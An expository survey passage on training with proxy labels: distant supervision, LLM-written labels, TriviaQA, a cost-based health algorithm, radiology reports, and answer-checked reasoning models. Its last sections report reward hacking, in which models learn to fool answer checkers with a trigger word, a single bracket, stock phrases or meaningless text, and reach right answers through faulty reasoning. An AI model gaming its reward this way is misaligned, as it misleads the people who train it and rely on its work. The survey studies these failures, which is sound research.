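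Many methods for learning from unreliable labels also need some reliable ones, because researchers use a validation set with human labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether training directly on those examples would be better.

"Weaker Than You Think" compared five methods for training classifiers on automatically labelled data, using eight English datasets, including two for relation extraction. With human-labelled validation examples, all the methods produced classifiers that were more accurate than the automatic labels. Without those examples, the classifiers were about as accurate as the automatic labels or worse. Using automatically labelled validation examples to choose settings worked no better than choosing settings at random.

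Training a language model directly on the full human-labelled validation sets beat all the methods for automatic labels in almost every case. With fewer than five human-labelled examples per class, COSINE, one of the best of those methods, was still ahead of direct training. For relation extraction, direct training often caught up once it had 10 to 20 examples per relation, which is at most about 200 sentences for either dataset.

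Training on the automatic labels first and then on the human labels often gave better results than training on either alone. But with 50 human-labelled examples per class, the automatic labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

The most useful human labels included some that contradicted the automatic ones. Zhu, Shen and colleagues varied how often the two sets agreed, and found that performance was best at around 50% agreement and fell substantially above 70%. Examples on which the labels agree can reinforce a mistaken pattern that contradictory examples would expose.

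They also followed networks through training, which helps show whether closer agreement with a proxy can eventually make a classifier worse. A language model pre-trained on a large amount of text was trained only on the automatic labels, but at first it matched the human labels better. Later it moved towards the automatic labels, so stopping early gave a more accurate classifier. Models pre-trained on much less text fitted the automatic labels sooner and struggled to become more accurate than those labels.

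The strong form of Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, but most of these automatic labels came from simple rules about wording, not from a knowledge base. Such rules may make different mistakes from a database lookup, so the results don't show how many human labels would be enough for distant supervision.

Researchers also disagree about how useful automatic labels are in general. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) defends them but applies a similar standard, counting them as useful only if a classifier that uses them does significantly better than one trained on the human-labelled validation examples alone.

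### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose a researcher has unlimited sentences with labels from a knowledge base, but no information about what any sentence expresses. For a wording x, the labels give only one number, the share that are positive. The earlier formula for this share contains three unknowns: how often sentences with this wording express the relation (η), and the rates of false negative and false positive labels (a and b). Many combinations of the three give the same share, and more data only makes the estimate of that share more accurate.

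The invented phrases "launched" and "director at" show why this matters. At least two explanations fit their labels exactly:

| | "Launched" | "Director at" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 20% | 25% |
| Explanation A | Always states founding; the knowledge base misses 80% of the pairs | Never states founding; 25% of the directors happen to be listed founders |
| Explanation B | Never states founding; 20% of the pairs happen to be listed | Always states founding; the knowledge base misses 75% of the pairs |

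Anyone who knows English can see that A is correct. A program given only the labels would receive the same data under either explanation, so it would produce the same classifier. A classifier that is right about both phrases under A would be wrong about both under B. Held-out evaluation can't distinguish the two explanations either.

The program needs an extra assumption, which may favour the wrong explanation. If it assumes that a and b are the same for all phrases and add up to less than 1, it will rank "director at" above "launched". The at-least-once assumption can also lead to the wrong explanation. If "director at" appears in the only sentence about some listed founder, then under that assumption the sentence must express founding, which rules out A.

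Comparing two knowledge bases, such as Freebase and Wikidata, would miss many wrong labels because both would often make the same errors. Both are likely to list a well-known founder, and neither lookup uses what the sentence says. Researchers can sometimes estimate error rates from disagreements between sources of labels, but Sam and Kolter point out in *Losses over Labels* that classic methods for combining labels from several people make "strong assumptions" about those people. A common one is that their errors are independent, and shared errors violate that assumption.

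Pre-trained language models add information from outside the labels. Their training text uses "launched" in many contexts, which may explain why more pre-training helped the networks in Zhu, Shen and colleagues' experiments. Relying on such a model assumes that what it learned about the phrase is more reliable than the new labels. The model may also have learned who founded which company, so its answer could come from stored facts instead of the sentence.

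Zhu, Shen and colleagues note that a known error rate might replace human-labelled examples for choosing some settings. Knowing this rate would rule out some explanations, but estimating it would normally require someone to read a sample of sentences.

Reading even ten sentences with each phrase would be enough to distinguish A from B. Choosing which phrases to check is harder. A small random sample will miss most of the rare phrases. A list ranked by agreement with the knowledge base, like the one Sterckx and colleagues used, can leave out phrases whose pairs the knowledge base seldom lists.

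## Do labels written by language models avoid the problem?

A language model can do some of the reading that distant supervision leaves out. It can be asked whether a sentence states a given relation, so its label is meant to capture what the text expresses (S), not what a database lists (K). But language models have learned many of the facts in knowledge bases, so a model may answer "yes" because a fact is true, even if the sentence doesn't state it.

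### Asking about the sentence

Keinan and colleagues used this method to clean their Hebrew dataset. They took a Wikidata fact about two entities in a Wikipedia passage and asked the model whether the passage explicitly stated that relation. For the sentence that calls McNamee a managing director, the right answer about founding would be no, even if Wikidata lists him as a founder.

They compared the models' answers with human labels on 500 examples. The last row of the table, calculated from the share of positive examples, gives the score for accepting every Wikidata fact.

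| Labelling method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.915 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.890 |
| Older filter based on a smaller language model, after tuning | 0.784 |
| Accepting every fact | 0.761 |

The top three models performed too similarly to rank. All four were well ahead of the last row, but the older filter barely beat it.

Keinan and colleagues had used these examples to choose their prompts and settings, so they also tested Gemma on 500 new ones. Its F1 was 0.844, compared with 0.684 for accepting every fact. Gemma scored 0.944 on new examples of relations from the first set, but 0.776 on relations that weren't in it. The researchers attribute the drop to the change of relations. But they had not trained Gemma on the first set, so the other relations may be harder to judge, or passages may state them less often.

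### What a model could answer from memory

Researchers who study generated text distinguish factual outputs, which match the real world, from faithful outputs, which reflect the input (*SCOPE*, 2025). If a language model labels a sentence using a fact it recalls rather than what the sentence says, the label can be factual but unfaithful, which is the same fault as a false positive label from a knowledge base.

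Models can recall a fact after only an indirect mention. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested nine open models on 1,742 facts. One prompt describes a traveller who must fill in government forms and asks indirectly for the country's official language. On English prompts of this kind, the models were right about 73% to 80% of the time. Because the prompts required the models to supply a fact, the results show what the models had stored but not whether they would mistake a stored fact for something a passage states.

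### Separating reading from recall

Replacing real names with invented ones removes most of what a model could recall. *LGM* (2025) describes a small test of this kind with DeepSeek V3, which replaced everyday words with invented ones, such as "Alitayas" for "tree". The model was 95% accurate at extracting relations such as one thing being a kind of another. However, the test used ordinary concepts instead of people or companies, and a model could easily recognize trees from a description of "perennial woody plants" with branches and leaves. Success with invented words also doesn't show that a model will ignore stored facts when it has them. Testing that would require comparing its answers on the same sentences with real and invented names.

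A name can mislead a model that has no stored facts about the person. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the context says that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. Mistral-7B, a small, older model, answered that neither lives in Russia, citing the Chinese origin of Li Wei's name.

Another test gives the model a document that contradicts a fact it probably learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in a 2021 study but followed it about 96% of the time in a later one. One explanation is that the first study swapped one name in an existing passage, leaving other details that didn't fit, while the second used passages written to support the false claim. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) supports this explanation. Replacing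 a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the passage's answer in all 31 models tested, by a median of 0.19.

Jeripity Venkata then gave five newer models false statements about 450 facts, mostly about creative works. In one condition, the model received only the statement and a question. In the other, it first answered the question from memory and then received the statement. The table shows how often each model gave the statement's answer.

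| Model | Statement first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% |

After answering from memory, models were less likely to accept a false statement about a well-known subject than one about an obscure subject. GPT-5.5 accepted 95% of the false statements about the most obscure third of subjects and 71% of those about the most famous third. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time in a test of 100 facts. Anyone using a model to label text should tell it to use only the document and avoid asking about the fact earlier in the same conversation.

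These high scores partly reflect how little some of the models could recall. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so in many cases the model had no correct answer in memory to conflict with the false statement. The statements were also short and direct. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used longer passages and questions that could require some inference. Even with instructions to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored beliefs than when the passage matched them. Contradictions had little effect when the task was just to copy the sentence containing the answer.

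Contradiction tests show whether a model accepts a false claim that the text states, but this case matters less for labelling. Distant supervision mostly goes wrong when a claim is true but the text doesn't state it, so the model has no competing statement to follow. Datasets such as *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), which swaps names to train models to follow a document over their memory, target cases where the text contradicts what the model remembers.

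The Hebrew dataset tests the second case directly, because each negative example is a listed fact that the passage doesn't state. One passage describes the 2000 Copa Libertadores, a South American football competition, and mentions Brazil and Venezuela. Most of the models Keinan and colleagues tested answered yes when asked whether the passage states that the two countries share a border. Passages expressed only 19% of the "borders" facts in the first set and 13% of the "diplomatic relations" facts. The best models handled both relations well, but weaker ones often answered yes when the passage didn't state the fact.

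Another passage gives the Serbian name of an island in Belgrade after the words "in Serbian". The fact in question was that Serbian is Serbia's official language. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no with every prompt, while open models answered yes in 16 of 72 combinations of model and settings. An annotator had also made the mistake of answering yes in an earlier round of labelling.

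A model recalling stored facts would make these errors, but so might one that infers a border from any text that groups two South American countries together. Testing false facts too could help distinguish these explanations. Brazil borders Venezuela but not Chile, so researchers could take a passage that mentions all three countries and ask whether it says that Brazil borders each of the other two. A model that answered yes only for Venezuela would be using stored knowledge. The Hebrew test sets can't provide this comparison because they contain only facts that Wikidata lists.

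None of these studies tested the newest models. The most recent OpenAI model in the contradiction tests is GPT-5.5, and Keinan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in August 2026. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, but there are no results to show it.

### Finding relations that aren't there

Some models assign a relation to almost any pair. In *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B a list of relations that included "no relation". On SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts, it chose some other relation for 1,430 of the 1,475 unrelated pairs (97%). Recall of memorized facts is an unlikely cause, because the pairs were technical terms rather than famous people and places.

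A larger model from the same family, with 72 billion parameters, still did this for 87% of the unrelated pairs. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the rate to 33%, and ordinary fine-tuning on labelled sentences reduced it to 11%. Yang and colleagues' method, which shortens each sentence to the words connecting the two entities and adds further training, reduced it to 5.5%. These Qwen models date from 2024, and the Hebrew results suggest that newer models are much better at rejecting unrelated pairs. The form of the question may also matter, since Keinan and colleagues asked about one relation at a time instead of offering a list.

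### Using models with distant supervision

Keinan and colleagues kept the database lookup and used language models as a filter. They published a label only if three models agreed on it, which left about 1.5 million labels from 2.6 million candidates. On the held-out test examples where the three agreed, about 10% of the positive labels were wrong. Without the filter, 48% of the facts in that test set had no support in the passage.

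The filter can't find a stated fact that Wikidata lacks, because the models only receive questions about listed facts.

Rathore and colleagues combined the two methods differently in a system called HYDRE. PARE, an extractor trained on Freebase labels, first picks the five most likely relations for a sentence. For each relation, HYDRE finds a bag of training sentences that PARE scores highly for that relation and that resembles the new sentence. It picks one sentence from the bag as an example. The language model receives the examples with their labels and makes the final choice.

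In the New York Times test described earlier, this raised GPT-4o's score from 56 to 63. PARE's five candidates alone raised it to 59, and randomly chosen examples of those candidates raised it to 60. The effect was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, whose score rose from 31 to 52.

The knowledge base still influences HYDRE's answers. PARE's shortlist includes only about 85% of the correct relations, and the language model tends to choose the relation PARE ranks first. The examples also carry the labels of their whole bag, so some may be labelled with a relation that their sentence doesn't state. HYDRE still sometimes confuses advisers with founders, which resembles the earlier problem with directors. Very few of the test sentences have no relation, so the scores are weak evidence of whether HYDRE can reject a true but unstated fact.

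*M-BRe* (Li, Dai and Li, 2025) labels sentences without a knowledge base. It picks two entities from an unlabelled sentence and uses a language model to identify the relation the sentence expresses between them. Prompting the model with a separate yes-or-no question for every relation gave better labels than prompting it with one long list, but took far longer. M-BRe therefore divides the relations into groups of about six, with similar relations in different groups. The model chooses one relation from each group and then answers a yes-or-no question about each choice. This was about as accurate as asking about every relation and took less than half the time.

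Because M-BRe can label any pair in the text, it can find facts that no database lists. It can also add relations that the text doesn't express. Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-14B on 207 TACRED sentences. Its F1 was 76% when any answer that included the right relation counted as correct, but about 40% on a measure that penalised extra relations.

Even so, the language model's labels helped when there were few human labels. An extractor trained on two human-labelled TACRED examples per relation scored 5.9%, and adding examples labelled by Qwen3-14B raised this to 21.1%. With eight human-labelled examples per relation, the score rose from 22.1% to 30.1%. On SemEval, another human-labelled dataset, the gain with eight examples per relation was only 1.3 points.

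### How the errors differ

The largest improvement should be in labels for facts that a sentence states but the knowledge base doesn't list. A language model doesn't need prior information about a small or new company to identify a sentence that says someone launched it.

In the earlier invented example, labels from a language model could put "launched" back above "director at" even if the model sometimes relies on memory. If the model labeled every "launched" sentence correctly but wrongly labeled as positive the quarter of "director at" sentences that name listed founders, 100% of "launched" sentences and 25% of "director at" sentences would have positive labels, compared with 20% and 25% using the knowledge base.

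Labels written by language models contain fewer false positives than labels from knowledge-base matching, but the remaining ones probably still cluster around well-known facts and plausible relations. An extractor trained on them could learn a weaker version of the same shortcut, predicting a relation from the entity pair instead of from the sentence. More text about the same pairs probably wouldn't remove that shortcut.

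Language models also make labelling errors that change with the prompt. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied these errors in the labelling of names, which comes before the labelling of relations. They sorted the errors into missed names, invented names, wrong types and partly wrong boundaries. The table shows the share of errors in each category when gpt-oss-120b labelled the same text with different prompts.

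| Dataset and prompt | Missed | Invented | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, prompt with a schema | 27% | 32% | 25% | 17% |
| Wikipedia text, automatically refined prompt | 14% | 64% | 12% | 10% |
| News, prompt with a schema | 27% | 16% | 29% | 28% |
| News, automatically refined prompt | 21% | 19% | 50% | 10% |
| Medical abstracts, prompt with a schema | 63% | 19% | 0.3% | 18% |

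A database lookup can also miss names or give them the wrong type, but its errors don't depend on how an instruction is worded. Language models can still be the better choice overall. *DynClean* (2025) reports that labels from Llama 3.1 70B were more accurate than knowledge-base matching on a standard set of news articles, and that extractors trained on them also performed better.

The errors pass into smaller models trained on the labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that a model trained on language-model labels for OntoNotes, a large mixed collection, had an F1 of 65.5%, close to the language model's own 66.2%. A model trained on human labels reached 82.0%. The results were similar on three other datasets, which suggests that many of the errors follow patterns a smaller model can learn. Some of the errors may be differences in convention, because OntoNotes has 18 entity types and detailed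 rules about where a name begins and ends.

### Why agreement with the knowledge base proves little

When a language model and a knowledge base give the same label, the label may still be wrong, even though they used different methods. Both are more likely to give a positive label when a fact is true, and much of their information comes from the same public sources, including Wikipedia. A model that recalls a fact listed in the knowledge base will give the same label without using the sentence.

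The held-out Hebrew examples show how misleading agreement can be. The passages state only 52% of the listed facts, so a perfect reader would agree with Wikidata 52% of the time. A model that accepted all the stated facts, plus a quarter of the unstated ones from memory, would agree 64% of the time, and about 19% of its positive labels would be wrong. A model that accepted every listed fact would agree 100% of the time, and 48% of its positive labels would be wrong. On this set, agreement well above 52% would be a warning sign. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret when a database has gaps, because correct answers then look like mistakes, as they did under DocRED's labels.

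Agreement between several language models is better evidence, because each model was given the sentence. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Keinan and colleagues used three models, and about one in ten of the positive labels that all three accepted were still wrong, although some of these were probably close calls that people would disagree on too.

Using one model to check another has similar limits. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system that used DeepSeek V3 to fill gaps in a knowledge base. DeepSeek V3 labeled 33.7% of its own additions as strictly faithful, while Qwen2.5-7B labeled only 14.1% of them that way. Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model and may have been too strict, so the true figure is uncertain.

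A checker can also reject an answer that is faithful to its source passage because the answer is false. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether answers matched a reference answer based on a given passage. In one case, the passage said that people can treat toothache at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. One answer repeated this, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though the reference answer was just "yes". Over 50 examples, kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the annotators.

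## Where else do automatic labels record a stand-in for the target?

Distant supervision is one example of a common practice. When the thing people want to label takes a lot of work to judge, they use an existing record that tends to agree with it. Well-documented cases come from question answering, health care, medical imaging and the training of reasoning models. The last case differs because a program scores text that the model itself writes, so training can widen the gap between the record and the target.

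### The general form

Call the target T and the record R. In relation extraction, T is whether the sentence expresses the relation and R is whether the knowledge base lists it. A model trained on R learns to predict R from its input x. On average, for a given input,

E[R | x] = E[T | x] + E[R − T | x].

The last term is the average gap between record and target. If this gap is the same for every input, all the predictions are off by the same amount but still in the right order. If it varies, the model learns the gap along with the target, as it does with feature-dependent noise. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) analyzes this for linear regression. Errors unrelated to the inputs and the outcome leave the estimated coefficients right on average, while related errors systematically distort the predictions.

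*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) points out that a model can predict a proxy well without being accurate on the true label when the difference between them isn't random. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists documented cases from medicine, the courts and teacher hiring.

| Case | Record used as the label | Target | What the record is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation extraction | The knowledge base lists the fact | The sentence expresses it | The two names |
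| Question answering | The document contains the answer's words | The document supports the answer | A text search |
| Health care | Next year's medical costs | Illness | Insurance claims |
| Medical imaging | The radiologist's report mentions a condition | The image shows it | The image, plus the patient's history |
| Reasoning models | The final answer matches the answer key | The reasoning is sound | The last line of the solution |

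### Documents that contain the answer

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA*, a dataset for programs that answer questions by finding the answer in a document. They took about 95,000 questions and answers from trivia websites and collected web pages and Wikipedia articles for each question. They kept a document if it contained the answer's words, assuming that any such document answers the question.

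The answer to one question, about which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that describes the film only as a 1961 war film directed by J. Lee Thompson contains the answer but doesn't link the film to the campaign. The documents average almost 2,900 words, so an answer has many chances to appear for an unrelated reason.

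A human annotator tried to answer more than 2,000 of the questions from the documents alone. The documents contained the necessary facts for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions. The assumption therefore failed for between a fifth and a quarter of the questions, less often than the assumption behind the New York Times labels.

Training added another approximation. To train BiDAF, the neural network they tested, to locate the answer in a document, Joshi and colleagues marked the first place where the answer's words appeared. In an article about the film, that would probably be the opening sentence, even if the sentence about the campaign came much later. A network could learn from such labels to pick a prominent film title without connecting it to the question.

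BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 40.3% of all the Wikipedia test questions and 44.9% of those that the annotator had verified. For web pages, the figures were 40.7% and 49.5%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a network can't find evidence that the document doesn't contain. Joshi and colleagues didn't train a second network on verified documents only, so the scores don't show how much the unsupported examples harmed training.

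### Costs in place of illness

Jacobs and Wallach's example of a model that treats cost as a measure of need comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the extra-care programme.

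The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results than white patients with the same score.

At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, cost. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to barriers such as transport and work, and to problems in the relationship between doctors and Black patients, including bias and lack of trust.

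To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

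| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group, while the group's share of all costs fell by only about four percentage points. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training method. This reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at the same risk score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

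The new label is also a stand-in, because it counts only the chronic conditions that doctors have diagnosed. People with poor access to care may have illnesses that it misses. If so, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The programme's managers want to know who would benefit most from extra care, and illness is only a stand-in for that.

Another possible repair is to leave an input out of the model, which resembles hiding the names from a relation extractor. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* derives conditions under which this is guaranteed to improve a proxy-trained model's predictions of the true outcome. An input can be useful for predicting the proxy because it predicts how the proxy differs from the true outcome.

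### Reports in place of images

Programs that look for disease in X-rays need hundreds of thousands of labelled images. Radiologists have already written a report on most hospital X-rays, so researchers use software to extract the labels from the reports. The report's text is then a stand-in for what the image shows, so even software that read every report perfectly would give some images the wrong label.

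In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), Olatunji, Yao and colleagues had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest X-rays and another group label the matching reports. In 239 cases the report read as normal but the image looked abnormal, and in 194 cases it was the other way round. Most of the disagreement came from findings that didn't call for any action. Radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, so they often leave out an old person's spinal wear or a tube that everyone knows is there. The reports mentioned only 43% of the devices and foreign objects visible in the images.

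Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, made a similar comparison on 500 X-ray studies. Five radiologists voted on each image, and another read the summary section of each report. Kappa between the image and report labels averaged 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain statements. The direction of the errors varied between conditions:

| Condition | In the image but not the report | In the report but not the image |
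|---|---|---|
| Widened central chest | 223 | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Medical devices | 53 | 13 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 26 | 49 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 11 | 65 |

The first row mostly reflects a labelling convention. The instructions for labelling reports were to mark only the most specific condition, so a report with an enlarged heart got no label for a widened chest. The other rows reflect how radiologists work. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, so a report may not mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Fluid shows the opposite pattern because the reporting radiologist had seen earlier X-rays and could write that it had "decreased", when too little remained for someone with only the new image to call it present.

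The errors therefore depend on things a model may be able to detect in the image. If reports from intensive care tend to leave out enlarged hearts, a model could learn to give a lower score for an enlarged heart whenever the image shows an intensive care patient's tubes and wires. Jain and colleagues did not test for this.

Even so, a network trained on these labels did well. Its AUROC against the radiologists' image labels was 0.875, so it would usually score a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so scores that are uniformly too low don't reduce it. There was no comparison network trained on image labels, so it remains unknown how much, if at all, using reports hurt performance.

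Jain and colleagues also tried to predict the image labels from the reports. Ordinary labelling software had an average F1 of 0.54. Adding a simple statistical model, fitted to the radiologists' labels for the 500 studies, raised this to 0.65. The model could learn, for example, that a report of an enlarged heart usually means a widened chest too. VisualCheXbert, which replaced the software with a language model trained on a vision network's output, reached 0.68. A few hundred studies that radiologists had labelled from the images were therefore enough to get most of the improvement.

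### Right answers in place of sound reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with an answer key, and training makes the solutions whose answers match more likely. Rewarding the final answer may be right for a user who only needs the answer, but a correct answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive for a user who wants to rely on the argument or hopes the method will work on the next problem.

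*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another, the "miracle step", is a sudden jump from a confused derivation to the correct result.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used language models as judges to measure how common faulty solutions are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured this by combining the judgments of physicists and language models.

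| Source | Models | Problems | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Three open models | Mathematics | 20% to 40% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 26% |
| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | 32 selected mathematics problems | 14% to 48% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 hard physics questions | 16% |

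The third row overstates the general rate, because Mang and colleagues chose problems on which a small model had found the right answer only by faulty reasoning. The rates also depend on what counts as a fault. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim in the working, even if the rest of the argument didn't depend on it. Ding and colleagues found that many models used as judges flag trivial things such as an unsimplified fraction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual study of olympiad problems in which only 12.5% of the right answers from o1, a 2024 model, came with a fully correct solution.

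A right answer is still useful evidence that a solution is sound. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution when one model's answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong.

Some of the faulty solutions probably come from memory, much as an extractor may recall a birthplace that the sentence doesn't give. Mang and colleagues made their model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. They treat this as a correlation, not proof of memorisation.

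During training, the reward can't distinguish sound solutions from faulty ones if both reach the right answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a reward of this kind on tasks where a program could also check the reasons for a decision. Given a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one, the reward ranked them incorrectly 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

Ding and colleagues found that as Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained, its accuracy rose while the share of its right answers that came from faulty solutions stayed near 30%. Sound solutions must therefore have become more common too, so the target improved along with the proxy. When the researchers penalised faulty solutions, accuracy on a competition test rose more slowly at first but ended higher than without the penalty.

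Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a model that scored the whole solution against a list of criteria for each problem. The trained model produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of competition problems, up from 26.7%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, perhaps because the solutions were longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results, but a check against human judgments found no sign that it favoured the new model.

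### When the model writes what gets scored

A classifier trained on a fixed dataset can learn the errors in the labels but can't add to them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that a program scores, and each round of training changes what the model writes next. If the program wrongly accepts some kind of output, the model can learn to produce more of it.

A common training method, GRPO, shows how this happens. It compares each solution's reward r with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

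advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve. All eight are wrong, but one gets a reward of 1 because it opens with a phrase that makes the checker accept it. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training will then make the model more likely to use the phrase. Unlike a correct method, the phrase works on every problem, so the model may soon use it everywhere.

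Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A trigger word that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it didn't earn enough reward. In a third, a language model was the checker, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

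Testing the checker in advance may not reveal the problem. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a checker that did well on a fixed set of answers. During training, the model learned to fool it with a single bracket or long strings of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. An audit of a checker can therefore go out of date as the model changes, unlike an audit such as Riedel and colleagues', which remains valid as long as the sentences stay the same.

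Models can still exploit a reward that is closer to the target. Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model then left out uncertain steps, which made its reasoning harder to follow. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak checker with a stronger one on medical and scientific questions. The stronger checker reduced exploitation, but a reference panel still rejected some of the improvements it rewarded.

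### Where the comparison with relation extraction fails

Records differ greatly in how closely they are based on the input. A knowledge base supplies a sentence's label without anyone reading the sentence, but a radiologist looks at the image before writing the report. Some errors in reports therefore involve borderline cases, which damage a model's ranking less than errors on clear ones. This may partly explain why the X-ray network did well. When an intensive care report omits a heart condition, the error is closer to those in relation extraction, since the condition can be obvious in the image.

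People can also check some targets much more easily than others. Most readers can tell in a few seconds whether a sentence reports a founding. In the physics study, the physicists and the language models disagreed about whether a solution contained an error in about a fifth of cases, and when both found one, they identified the same step only half the time. Illness is even harder to check, because every available measure of it depends on someone having examined the patient. A few hundred human labels may repair a relation extractor or an X-ray labeller, but equally good labels may not be available for errors in physics solutions or for illness.

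Replacing the record worked well in health care because the hospital had another record with different errors. Relation extraction has no such replacement, because a second knowledge base would share most of the first one's errors.

The danger that a model will search for errors in its reward is lowest in ordinary relation extraction, where the sentences and labels are fixed. It was intermediate in Sun's experiment with Qwen3-8B, where the model couldn't change the documents or the DocRED labels but could change how many relations it listed.
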